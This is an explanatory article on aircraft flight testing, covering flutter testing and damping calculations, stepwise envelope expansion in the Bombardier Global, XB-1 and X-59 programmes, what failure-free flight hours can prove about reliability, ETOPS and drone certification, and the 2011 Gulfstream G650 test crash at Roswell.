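where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, defined more fully below. At 5 cycles a second and a damping ratio of minus 2 per cent, the vibration doubles every 1.1 seconds. If an engineer needs three seconds to notice it, call the pilot and get a response, it will have grown more than sixfold. At 10 cycles a second and minus 5 per cent it doubles every fifth of a second, so no warning by radio can help. The abort limit for flutter has to stop the crew while the damping is still comfortably positive.

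### Shaking an aircraft on purpose

In the early years of aviation, Kehoe writes, crews checked for flutter by flying to the maximum speed and seeing whether the aircraft held together. The German engineer von Schlippe conducted the first formal flutter test in 1935. He used a spinning off-centre weight to shake the aircraft at its natural frequencies, flew faster in steps, and plotted the size of the vibration against airspeed. The same shaking caused rapidly growing vibration as the aircraft neared flutter, so he could estimate the flutter speed without reaching it. German teams used the method successfully on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording the response was inadequate.

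Modern tests still consist of shaking the structure, measuring its response and calculating how stable it is. Kehoe reviewed the main ways of doing the shaking:

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control pulses | The pilot jabs the stick or pedals | Pilots cannot repeat a jab exactly, and it excites little above 10 cycles a second |
| Oscillating controls | Electronics drive the control surfaces back and forth | The mechanisms that move them may be too slow for high frequencies |
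| Thrusters | Tiny rockets push the structure for about 20 thousandths of a second | Each rocket fires only once |
| Moving weights | A machine spins or slides a weight inside the wing or tail | It may shake too weakly at low frequencies, and its weight can alter the vibration |
| Vanes | A small aerofoil at the wing or tail tip swings to and fro | It adds weight and disturbs the airflow |
| Turbulence | The crew looks for rough air | Rough air is often too weak and mostly excites slow vibrations |

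An unstable aircraft can look stable if a flight test shakes it too weakly. In a 1950s test, a crew excited a tail fin with rudder pulses and saw nothing alarming. When they used thrusters instead, the fin fluttered 5 knots below a speed they had already flown. In 1986, flutter tests of a small agricultural aircraft, the Transavia PL-12, used control pulses and turbulence and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently because the weather shook the structure harder than the tests had.

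Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, pose another problem because the computers can weaken a sharp stick movement before it reaches the surfaces. The F-16XL, an experimental fighter, had a filter in its control system that smoothed out stick movements faster than about 1.6 cycles a second. A pilot who jabbed the stick would feel that he had jolted the aircraft hard, but the control surfaces would barely move.

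With a better exciter, the crew can sweep slowly through a range of frequencies to find those at which the structure responds strongly. The pattern of vibration at each of these frequencies is called a mode. One sweep took 90 seconds on the DC-10 airliner, and the F-14 fighter needed 489 sweeps to clear its basic envelope.

### From a fading vibration to a damping ratio

Once the exciter stops, a stable structure keeps vibrating for a while, with each swing smaller than the last. For a single mode, the movement follows

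$$x(t) = A\,e^{-\zeta\omega_n t}\cos(\omega_d t)$$

where $A$ is the starting size, $\omega_n$ the natural frequency in radians per second and $\omega_d = \omega_n\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}$ the slightly lower frequency at which the damped structure actually vibrates. The damping ratio $\zeta$ is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would just stop the structure from overshooting. At zero the vibration continues for ever, and below zero it grows.

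Engineers can find $\zeta$ from the peaks alone. If $x_0$ is the height of one peak and $x_n$ the height of the peak $n$ cycles later, the logarithmic decrement is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{x_0}{x_n}$$

and the damping ratio follows from it:

$$\zeta = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{4\pi^2+\delta^2}} \approx \frac{\delta}{2\pi}$$

Suppose a sensor at the wing tip shows a peak of 1.00 g and, three cycles later, one of 0.32 g. Then $\delta$ is 0.38 and the damping ratio is 6.0 per cent, so each peak is about 69 per cent as high as the one before. At 2.4 per cent damping, each peak would be 86 per cent as high as the one before.

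For decades engineers did this by hand on paper strip charts, and since the 1970s computers have estimated frequency and damping within moments. The formula assumes that only one mode is ringing. Two modes with similar frequencies interfere, so the peaks rise and fall instead of fading smoothly, and engineers have to separate the modes before using the formula. They also have to check which measure of damping a chart uses, because many flutter charts, including several in Kehoe's review, plot structural damping, $g$, which is roughly twice the damping ratio.

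### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team is testing a new aircraft in steps of 20 knots at a fixed altitude. Before the flight, the team sets a minimum of 3.0 per cent damping for the mode that worries it most. The crew may go to a new speed only if the engineers predict damping above that minimum, and must slow down if the measured damping is below it.

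| Speed (knots) | Predicted damping (%) | Measured damping (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | From the computer model | 6.0 | Continue |
| 320 | From the computer model | 5.4 | Continue |
| 340 | 4.8 | 4.5 | Continue |
| 360 | 3.6 | 2.4 | Stop |

The engineers make each later prediction by extending a straight line through the last two measurements. Between 320 and 340 knots the damping fell by 0.9 percentage points, so they expect it to fall by another 0.9 and predict 3.6 per cent at 360 knots. That is above the floor, so the test director clears the test point. The crew measures 2.4 per cent and slows down.

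A more careful prediction would not have prevented this. The damping fell by 0.6 points in one step and 0.9 in the next, so a cautious engineer might have assumed the drops would keep growing and expected the next to be 1.2. That would have left damping at 3.3 per cent, still above the floor.

The estimated speed at which flutter begins changes far more than the damping does. After the 340-knot point, the straight line reached zero damping at 440 knots, which seemed comfortably far off. A line through the last two measurements now reaches zero at 383 knots, and a curve through the last three reaches it at about 375. The next planned point, 380 knots, is between those two estimates.

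The low reading may be a false alarm. Kehoe notes that weak excitation tends to make damping estimates scatter widely and come out too low. The team can check this on the ground, or shake the aircraft harder at a speed it has already cleared. It can't assume in flight that the true damping is higher than the estimate. Until the team has explained the drop, 340 knots remains the highest cleared speed.

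### When a damping trend misleads

Extrapolation worked in two of Kehoe's cases. On a KC-135, a military tanker fitted with upturned wing tips, two modes with frequencies near 3 cycles a second began to interact as speed rose. Their damping fell gradually, so the team was able to stop in time when going faster was no longer safe. An F-16 fighter with a particular load of missiles and fuel tanks offered a better check, because its vibration stopped growing at a limited size and the crew could safely fly to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier damping measurements came close to the speed at which the vibration began.

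Both aircraft lost damping slowly, but others become unstable within a few knots. Kehoe doubted that the techniques of his day could predict such changes accurately or soon enough, so he called extrapolation from one point to the next questionable. He considered the acceleration between points the most critical part of a flutter test, when engineers have no calculated damping and must watch the raw signals and rely on experience. If the invented aircraft above had begun to flutter at 355 knots, nobody would have measured the 2.4 per cent damping that stopped the test.

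Smaller steps reduce this danger but require more flights. Crews can also combine the measurements with a mathematical model of the aircraft, as NASA engineers did in a tool called the flutterometer. According to Tech Briefs, it predicts unstable conditions from the current test point, so the team can judge how large the next increase can safely be. Tech Briefs calls damping trends "traditional, but unreliable". A model can predict a sudden instability before the damping begins to fall, but only if it includes the mechanism that causes the instability.

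Another method, the Zimmerman-Weissenburger flutter margin, combines the frequencies and decay rates of two modes into one number. That number is easier to extrapolate than damping because it usually falls more smoothly. NASA compared five methods, including this one, the flutterometer and plain damping trends, on an experimental wing built for the purpose. According to Tech Briefs, theory and simple test cases had supported all five, but nobody had thoroughly evaluated them in flight before then.

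### The Bombardier Global dives of 2021

In May 2021 Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, dived a business jet faster than sound, although no customer would ever be allowed to fly it that fast. The reason lay in the required gap between operating speed and dive speed. Where Mach effects limit the speed, eCFR sets the standard margin between design cruising speed and design dive speed at 0.07 Mach. The existing Global 7500 had a maximum operating speed of Mach 0.925, and Bombardier wanted Mach 0.94 for its successor, the Global 8000. If the design cruising speed equals the operating limit, the lowest value the rules allow, then

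$$0.925 + 0.07 = 0.995 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.94 + 0.07 = 1.01$$

With the standard margin, raising the operating limit by Mach 0.015 thus moved the dive speed past the speed of sound, to Mach 1.01. With the absolute minimum margin of 0.05, which a designer has to justify by analysis, the dive speed would have stayed below it, at Mach 0.99. The higher figure is consistent with Bombardier's tests, in which crews reached Mach 1.015.

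Aviation Week's *Don't Try This At Home* (2022) describes the campaign through the accounts of two Bombardier test pilots, Ed Grabman and Jeff Karnes. The crews expanded the envelope from Mach 0.985 to Mach 1.015 in steps of 0.01. They started each dive at around 49,000 feet and Mach 0.88 and had to recover by 37,000 feet. That left 15 to 22 seconds at the target speed, during which they deliberately vibrated the structure in every axis and checked the controls in pitch, roll and yaw. Then they extended the spoilers, panels on the wing that add drag, and pulled out at 1.5 to 2 g. One dive was too short to collect all the data, so they repeated the dive at each speed.

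The short time ruled out the usual frequency sweeps with a vane, so Bombardier went back to control pulses. Software in the flight control system made the pulses instead of the pilot, which avoided the unevenness of manual inputs. The crew also flew in a direct control mode, outside the software's overspeed protection.

Each dive had to be aimed carefully, because a sudden 6-knot increase in headwind or 5-degree change in air temperature could raise the Mach number by 0.01, as much as a whole step. Bombardier worked out dive angles in a simulator beforehand and used daily weather soundings to predict where wind and temperature would change. During each climb, engineers on the ground measured the real conditions and sent the pilots a corrected angle and target, and the pilots held the angle to within one degree. Steps much smaller than 0.01 would have been pointless, because a change in wind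 or temperature could have pushed the aircraft past the next test point.

Test pilots and engineers at the 2012 Flight Test Safety Workshop were warned against choosing dive targets by judgement alone. Bombardier's figures support this advice. An experienced pilot can sense that a dive is getting steep, but cannot sense a layer of colder air a few thousand feet below. Choosing a target by judgement also leaves the team with no prediction to compare with the result, so if they overshoot, they learn little about why.

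The safeguards resembled those of other high-risk tests, with additions for supersonic flight. The crews flew in restricted airspace at least 12 miles off the California coast and never dived toward land, because of the shock wave. They stayed within 90 nautical miles of the telemetry trailer. The jet had a recovery parachute in the tail and two emergency exits that the crew could open in flight. A NASA F/A-18 fighter served as the chase plane.

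On one dive the crew heard a loud bang and broke off the test. Inspectors found no damage and could not explain the noise. An engineer later noticed in camera footage that air pressure had bent a panel between the wing and the fuselage, and that the panel popped back when the aircraft slowed. After a further inspection found no damage, the team resumed testing, and the panel bent and popped back on most later recoveries. Resuming was defensible because the team had the cause on film and had inspected the panel. It carried a small risk, since a crew that expects a bang on every recovery may not notice one with a different cause.

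Another test ended early when the instruments showed Mach 1.05, well beyond the highest target. The reading was false because the chase aircraft, which was there for safety, had moved too close along the line of flight, and its shock wave had struck the cone that the jet trailed to measure air pressure. The crew were still right to stop, because they relied on that reading to stay within limits, could not have known during the dive that it was false, and lost only one run by stopping.

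The aircraft handled well. The pilots reported little buffet and no Mach tuck, in which the nose drops by itself as shock waves shift the lift backwards. The ailerons did not reverse either, as they can when air loads twist a wing so much that the aircraft rolls the wrong way. The engineers had expected the minor uneven pitching and rolling moments that appeared during acceleration. These are the manufacturer's own conclusions, and at the time it still had to repeat the work in official certification tests.

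### The XB-1 and the X-59

Bombardier was extending a proven aircraft by a few hundredths of Mach, whereas Boom Supersonic's XB-1, a small supersonic demonstrator, started with no proven limits. Boom's *Expect the Unexpected During Flight Test* lists what the team added on each flight. On the first flight, the pilot left the landing gear down so the team had one less system to worry about. He raised it on the second. On the third, he tried the largest pitch and yaw angles the team expected to need. The fourth flight reached 2.78 g and was the first to use the flutter exciter. The fifth reached Mach 0.69, the sixth 20,000 feet and the seventh Mach 0.82.

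On the XB-1's eighth flight, the pilot switched off the system that helps stabilise the plane and flew at Mach 0.8. The XB-1 had already flown slightly faster with the system on, so the team was testing a failure within a known range of speeds. In January 2025 the aircraft exceeded Mach 1.1, according to Aerospace America, and in February it made its second and last supersonic flight.

Erin Young, who helped lead the programme, considered the first flight the riskiest because it involved the most unproven systems, while Bingelis feared the flutter tests most. Before each XB-1 flight, one team member secretly added failures to a simulator session, such as a dead engine or a loss of hydraulic power, so that the others could practise handling surprises.

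NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin built to soften the sonic boom to a quiet thump, has had a longer programme. Its first flight, in October 2025, reached only 230 mph and 12,000 feet. dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Aircraft Makes Highest And Fastest Flight* (2026) reported that it had reached 32,000 feet by 7 April 2026, and 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95 later that month. According to NASA (2026), the crews then returned to lower altitudes and speeds to fill in the range they had passed through, and the team reviewed its results in late May before starting supersonic flights.

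The X-59 first flew faster than sound on 5 June, at Mach 1.1. Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reported that a week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA designed it for. That increase of Mach 0.3 equals thirty of Bombardier's steps. The faster pace is less worrying because Mach 1.4 lies within the range the X-59 was designed for, while Bombardier was exploring the edge of what a subsonic jet could do. The right step size depends on how close the limit is and how well engineers can predict what happens on the way there.

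After the X-59 reached its design point, months of performance testing remained at other altitudes and in other conditions, according to dpa-AFX's *X-59 Reaches Speed, Altitude For Future Quiet Supersonic Flights* (2026). An F-15 accompanied the early supersonic flights, and NASA accepted for the time being that the F-15's ordinary sonic booms would drown out the quiet thump the X-59 is built to produce. By late October the X-59 had made 41 flights and had reached Mach 1.53 and more than 56,000 feet, according to Ryan (2026), in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*. Lockheed Martin handed it over to NASA on 18 November, with envelope expansion still under way. Acoustic measurements come next, before NASA flies it over towns and asks residents what they heard.

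### Flying past the flutter speed

These crews all tried to stay away from flutter, but the operators of NASA's X-56A, an uncrewed research aircraft with very flexible wings, deliberately flew it past the speed at which its wings would have fluttered without computer control. Sensors detected the start of the vibration, and a computer moved the control surfaces many times a second to oppose it. The wing alone had negative damping at that speed, but the computer's corrections made the total damping positive, so the vibration died away.

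This could allow designers to build lighter and more slender wings, which save fuel but flutter at lower speeds. Healthy damping in an ordinary flutter test means that the structure is stable, but in the X-56A it meant that the structure was stable only as long as the sensors, the computer and the control surfaces kept working. If any of them failed beyond the natural flutter speed, the vibration would grow as fast as it would on a wing without active control, possibly within a second or two. Engineers in the control room therefore also have to know how much delay or error the control system can tolerate before it stops suppressing the flutter, and damping readings taken while everything works don't measure that margin.

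## How much can flight hours prove, before and after passengers are aboard?

Test points show engineers how an aircraft behaves at a given speed, altitude and load, but little about how often a pump, a computer or an engine will fail over years of service. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must therefore also fly the aircraft for a minimum number of hours in function-and-reliability tests, which check whether everything aboard keeps working.

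Section 21.35(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires at least 300 hours of flight testing for an aircraft with turbine engines of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours for any other aircraft. UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same minimums. The British rule exempts aeroplanes of up to 2,722 kilograms (6,000 pounds), but FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011) ended a similar American exemption for small turbine-powered aeroplanes.

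A busy long-haul airliner flies 300 hours in about a month, so 300 test hours are worth little unless they closely resemble service. Sassofia (2023), a training firm, quotes European guidance that at least 150 of the 300 should be on one aircraft built to the production standard. Crews should fly it on a continuous schedule, as an airline would, in varied weather and at different airfields. Even then, the regulation requires only "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft is reliable and works properly. Training material from ARSA (2025), an American association of aircraft repair companies, includes a true-or-false question on this point, in which "technical certainty" is the wrong answer.

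### What a failure-free run can show

Suppose a certain kind of failure happens at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for the rate:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

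After 300 hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is one per 100 hours, and after 150 hours it is one per 50. The aircraft may well be far more reliable than that, but one that failed on average once every 100 hours would still pass a 300-hour test one time in twenty.

The same result can be stated as a prediction. If someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance of another $t$ clean hours after $n$ clean ones is $n/(n+t)$. After 300 clean hours, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is 50%.

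All this assumes that the aircraft stays the same and that the test hours resemble the hours to come. A thousand hours of gentle cruising provide no evidence about flutter in a dive. By July 2026 Boeing's 777-9 test fleet had flown over 4,800 hours, which would give a bound of one failure per 1,600 hours if every hour had been free of failures and every aircraft identical. A development fleet meets neither condition, because its crews fly partly to find faults so that engineers can fix them.

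### One in a billion

Regulators want far lower rates than these for the worst failures. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their effects and gives a range of acceptable probabilities for each class. The table lists the upper end of each range and how many failure-free hours a manufacturer would need to demonstrate that probability by testing alone, according to the $3/n$ rule.

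| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

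The 300-hour test is only a tenth of the hours required in even the top row. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly the hours required in the bottom row.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic done for Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults together. Checking a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA warns against reading it as a goal for the accident rate.

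A manufacturer can't satisfy the rule with the number alone. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, the manufacturer can't dismiss it by calculating a probability below one in a billion. The limit is also approximate, since the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher as "on the order of" one in a billion.

### Why software is harder still

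Manufacturers can at least collect failure rates for mechanical parts from bench tests and other aircraft, but new software has no such record. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show new software to be reliable enough for life-critical uses.

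Software fails when an input reaches a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Since inputs arrive more or less at random, the failures also look random, and the same statistics apply. Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. With one copy running, a single failure would take about 1.14 million years on average to appear. With ten copies it would take 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. They doubted that anyone could afford more than ten.

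They then considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was fixed to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic chart suggested that the program would be good enough after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

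The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers given the same specification may make mistakes on the same difficult case. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

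A long test also can't settle whether the versions are independent. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the three were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 3.3 billion hours. If this actually happened once in 10 million hours, the team would most likely see no joint failure in a hundred years of testing, and would think the system about 300 times more reliable than it was.

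The argument doesn't apply to systems that rarely receive inputs. A system that receives one a month, instead of ten a second, needs so few correct answers that a fast test rig could run enough cases in about 16 days. Flight controls receive inputs far more often. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was somewhat more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. That is a good reason to measure reliability where possible, but it doesn't refute the argument about flight controls.

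Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Regulators could lower the required reliability to a level that tests can demonstrate, or they could give up on proving it by experiment. Regulators have in effect given up on experimental proof for airliners, and they have lowered the requirement for small delivery drones.

### What fills the gap

Manufacturers show most of an airliner's reliability by analysis. They break a catastrophe down into a combination of failures that are each common enough to measure, and multiply. Suppose a pump fails once in a million hours, and a backup takes over unless it has already failed without anyone noticing. If regular checks keep the chance of a dead backup below one in a thousand, then

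$$10^{-6}\ \text{per hour} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

Both figures are within reach, because a supplier with thousands of pumps in service can collect millions of hours on them. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers must also look for common causes, such as a broken fan blade that could cut two hydraulic pipes running side by side.

This arithmetic doesn't cover design errors, because nobody has a failure rate for a mistake in a specification. According to the FAA, exhaustive tests can find such errors in simple systems, but in complex ones nobody can list every state, or there are too many to test. Manufacturers therefore rely on development assurance. They write down the system's requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would be worse.

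This is the weakest part of the case, because careful work surely removes errors but nobody can say how many remain. Butler and Finelli's argument implies that no experiment could show which method of writing software is best at these levels of reliability. The best evidence is the service record of airliners, which the FAA considers good enough that it has kept the Concorde figures unchanged. That record is evidence for the method as a whole, but an individual analysis can still rest on a bad assumption, as the 737 MAX analysis did about how pilots would react.

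Flight tests mostly check this analysis. Test pilots deliberately shut down an engine to see whether the aircraft can still climb, while the analysis supplies the odds that an engine will fail. Ten successful tests would be weak statistical evidence on their own, since the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure would still be 26 per cent. They are convincing because the engineers predicted the rate of climb beforehand and the aircraft matched it, which suggests that the eleventh attempt will work for the same reasons. A measurement can also count against an aircraft before anything fails. In the invented flutter test described earlier, one low damping reading was enough to stop the test.

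### Widening a limit in service

Under the rules in eCFR, an airline that operates a type whose design has changed materially must normally fly at least 50 hours of its own proving tests for each kind of operation it plans. No ordinary passengers may be aboard. By the $3/n$ rule, 50 hours shows almost nothing about reliability. The flights mainly test whether the airline's crews, mechanics and dispatchers can run the aircraft on real routes.

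Once passengers are aboard, flight hours accumulate quickly enough for regulators to measure how often some failures happen, and they have used this record to widen one limit in steps. American rules long required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft with a good record. It extended this to 180 minutes in 1988 and can now approve longer times. These rules are called ETOPS, and the allowed time is called the diversion time.

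The longer the diversion, the more reliable the engines have to be. If each engine stops at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, either can fail first, and the other must then keep running for a diversion of $D$ hours. If the two failures are independent, the chance per flight hour of losing both is roughly

$$2\lambda \times \lambda D = 2\lambda^2 D$$

The table applies this to the target rates in § 21.4 of the federal regulations, which are averages over all aircraft of a type worldwide.

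| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Average hours between shutdowns | Chance of losing both engines, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1.1 |

For 120-minute diversions, the rate must fall to 0.02 after airlines make the required corrections, which lowers the last figure to 1.6. The targets therefore keep the chance of losing both engines to no more than a few in a billion, even as the diversion time nearly triples.

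A fleet in service can measure these shutdown rates. The usual route to approval requires 250,000 engine hours in service, in which an engine at the 180-minute target would shut down about five times. Five shutdowns still leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of about two, but they give a much better estimate than 300 hours without a failure. Nobody measures the rate of double failures, which is still estimated by assuming that engines fail independently.

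Boeing wanted the 777 approved to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had a service record, because a large twin without that approval would have been hard to sell for long ocean routes. Under the older approach, airlines would have needed a year of ordinary service to get 120 minutes, and another year at 120 to get 180. Boeing and the FAA agreed on special conditions instead. Boeing had to show that the design dealt with problems found on earlier twins. The engine ran through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and a test aircraft made about 1,000 flights the way an airline would. The FAA approved 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, about a week before United Airlines carried the first passengers.

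Those flights could not have shown the required shutdown rate. If they averaged two hours, they produced 4,000 engine hours. Even with no shutdowns, the upper bound on the rate would have been 0.75 per 1,000 hours, nearly 40 times the target of 0.02. Boeing had relied on deliberate stress, a search for known causes of failure, and engineering judgement instead of a service record. The approach worked, and in 2011 the FAA allowed some 777s up to 330 minutes. One success doesn't show how often the same approach would work, though it helped that the engineers could learn from ten years of shutdowns on other twins.

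The FAA can also narrow the limit again. In April 2018 it cut the allowed diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from as much as 330 minutes to 140, because compressor blades could crack. If one engine stopped, the other would have to run at higher power for a long time, which could worsen the cracks. The failure of one engine thus made the failure of the other more likely, whereas the formula above treats the two failures as independent.

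### Delivery drones

Small drones carry nobody, so regulators can accept a much higher failure rate and rely far more on flight hours as evidence. The FAA's criteria for the Wingcopter 198, a 53-pound delivery drone, published in the Federal Register (2022), base certification on durability-and-reliability testing. The manufacturer must fly the drone across its whole envelope for an agreed number of hours without a failure that leads to a loss of control, a flight outside the permitted area, an unfinished flight or an emergency landing outside the recovery zone.

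ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) sets out which drones qualify as low-risk. They must be electric, stay below 400 feet and avoid open-air crowds, and one pilot may control at most 20. Their kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, about that of a 1.5-tonne car at 15 mph. The Wingcopter has less than half that at its top cruising speed of 70 knots.

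EASA suggested that the FAA should also require a structured process for developing critical software. The FAA declined because it wanted to test the drone as a whole. That is defensible for a machine whose failures do so little harm that testers can let them happen and count them, but not for an airliner.

The required hours rise with the danger to people below, which the FAA no longer judges by population density alone. It first proposed to certify each drone for a maximum population density, shown by test. It dropped this because density is based on where people live, and a drone may follow an empty park through a city or cross an industrial estate that has no residents but is crowded by day. The hours now depend on the operating environment, so a drone spraying rural fields needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. The criteria contain no fixed table of hours,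 and each applicant agrees with the FAA on a method that suits the planned operations.

Requiring flight hours in strict proportion to the number of people at risk would quickly become impractical. If a crash over a city endangers a thousand times as many people as one over farmland, as in the earlier example, the same protection requires a crash rate a thousand times lower, and a thousand times as many crash-free hours to demonstrate it. If 100 hours were enough over farmland (an invented figure), the city would require 100,000, or nearly four years of non-stop flying by three drones. Limits on routes and speed therefore have to provide some of the protection.

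The Small UAV Coalition, a drone industry group, objected to requiring a test without failures. It asked the FAA not to restart the count of hours automatically after a failure if the manufacturer had found the cause and proved a remedy. Statistically, a longer test can make up for a failure. One failure in $n$ hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so 474 hours with one failure support the same claim as 300 with none. But the FAA replied that no percentage of failures was acceptable and that it wanted flight hours, without requiring analysis as part of the process. The stricter rule at least avoids arguments over whether a repair worked.

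Flight hours alone would not cover the edges of the envelope, so ASTM adds specific tests. These use at least three aircraft and include at least three flights at 105 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, and others with the load badly balanced. Crews also disable a motor, cut the radio link during take-off and landing, and switch off the control station in mid-flight. If one pilot controls several drones, the team triggers failures on at least three of them at once.

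The process has been slow. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), from a group of American universities, followed several applicants for 23 months and ended with eleven recommendations for improving it. The FAA (2024) reports that it had to extend the application for Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone because three years had passed without a certificate. EASA had also pointed out that a manufacturer with many test hours behind one configuration will find it hard to change anything. A software update written in an afternoon could call hundreds of those hours into question, and in 2022 the FAA was still working out how to handle such changes.

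## Why have stepwise widening and certification still ended in fatal accidents?

Test crews predict how the aircraft will behave at a test point, fly it, and compare the result with the prediction before moving to the next. People have still died, both on test flights and in airliners that had finished their tests. The process can fail because the prediction is wrong, or because engineers explain away an early sign that it is wrong. The step may also be too large, the crew may continue when it should stop, or the tests may leave out a condition that later causes a fatal accident. In a few accidents, investigators established which of these happened.

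### The Gulfstream G650 at Roswell

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a business jet flying under an experimental certificate, crashed during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico. Both pilots and both flight test engineers died. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the crash to a stall at a lower angle of attack than Gulfstream had predicted.

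The crew was testing a take-off with one engine failing. At 105 knots one pilot pulled the right engine back to idle, and the other then raised the nose. As the aircraft lifted off, the outer part of the right wing stalled. The aircraft rolled right and dragged its wingtip. It then left the runway and hit a concrete structure, which ruptured a fuel tank. The NTSB judged the impact survivable, but smoke and fire killed all four on board.

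Close to the ground, a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) than it does higher up. Gulfstream knew this but underestimated the difference:

| Quantity on the accident flight | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Stall well above the ground | 14.7° |
| Gulfstream's allowance for being near the ground | 1.6° |
| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1° |
| Setting of the stall warning | 12.3° |
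| Actual stall | 11.2° |

The lead test engineer had recently cut the allowance from 2° to 1.6°, apparently because he misinterpreted data from earlier tests. Gulfstream later calculated that it should have been up to 3.25°. The warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, therefore began 1.7 seconds after the stall.

Less than four weeks before the crash, Gulfstream had also raised the warning threshold because the shaking kept interrupting tests. This cut the supposed margin from 1.5° to 0.8°. But the old setting would not have warned the crew in time either, because it would have triggered at 11.6° and the wing stalled at 11.2°.

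Two earlier flights could have exposed the error. On the first, in November 2010, the aircraft rolled 8° to the right just after lift-off. The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and immediately repeated the test. The angle of attack had peaked at about 11.5°, below the 12.2° at which Gulfstream then expected a stall. The pilot showed colleagues this figure at a briefing later that month, but nobody considered whether the wing had stalled early.

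The same thing happened on 14 March 2011. In the cockpit, the pilots attributed the roll to a stall. Afterwards one of them and the lead engineer checked the data, saw that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5°, and concluded that the aircraft could not have stalled because the predicted stall angle was at least 13°. They blamed a sideways slip, made worse by a stabilising system being off. They had used the prediction to dismiss the evidence against it. According to the NTSB, the data from these two flights were enough to work out the true stall angle. The two pilots who died at Roswell had each been at the controls for one of the earlier rolls.

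A second error set the takeoff speeds too low, which brought the aircraft closer to a stall. Gulfstream had promised that the G650 could take off within 6,000 feet, which required a low V2, the speed at which the aircraft climbs through 35 feet. It chose the lowest V2 the rules allowed, 1.13 times the reference stalling speed, and worked backwards to the speeds for raising the nose and lifting off. This method had worked on an earlier model, which could have achieved a V2 below the legal minimum. The FAA had since changed both the definition of stalling speed and the multiplier, and the G650 could not achieve a V2 as low as the new minimum. The target V2 on the last flight was 135 knots, and Gulfstream raised it to 150 after the crash.

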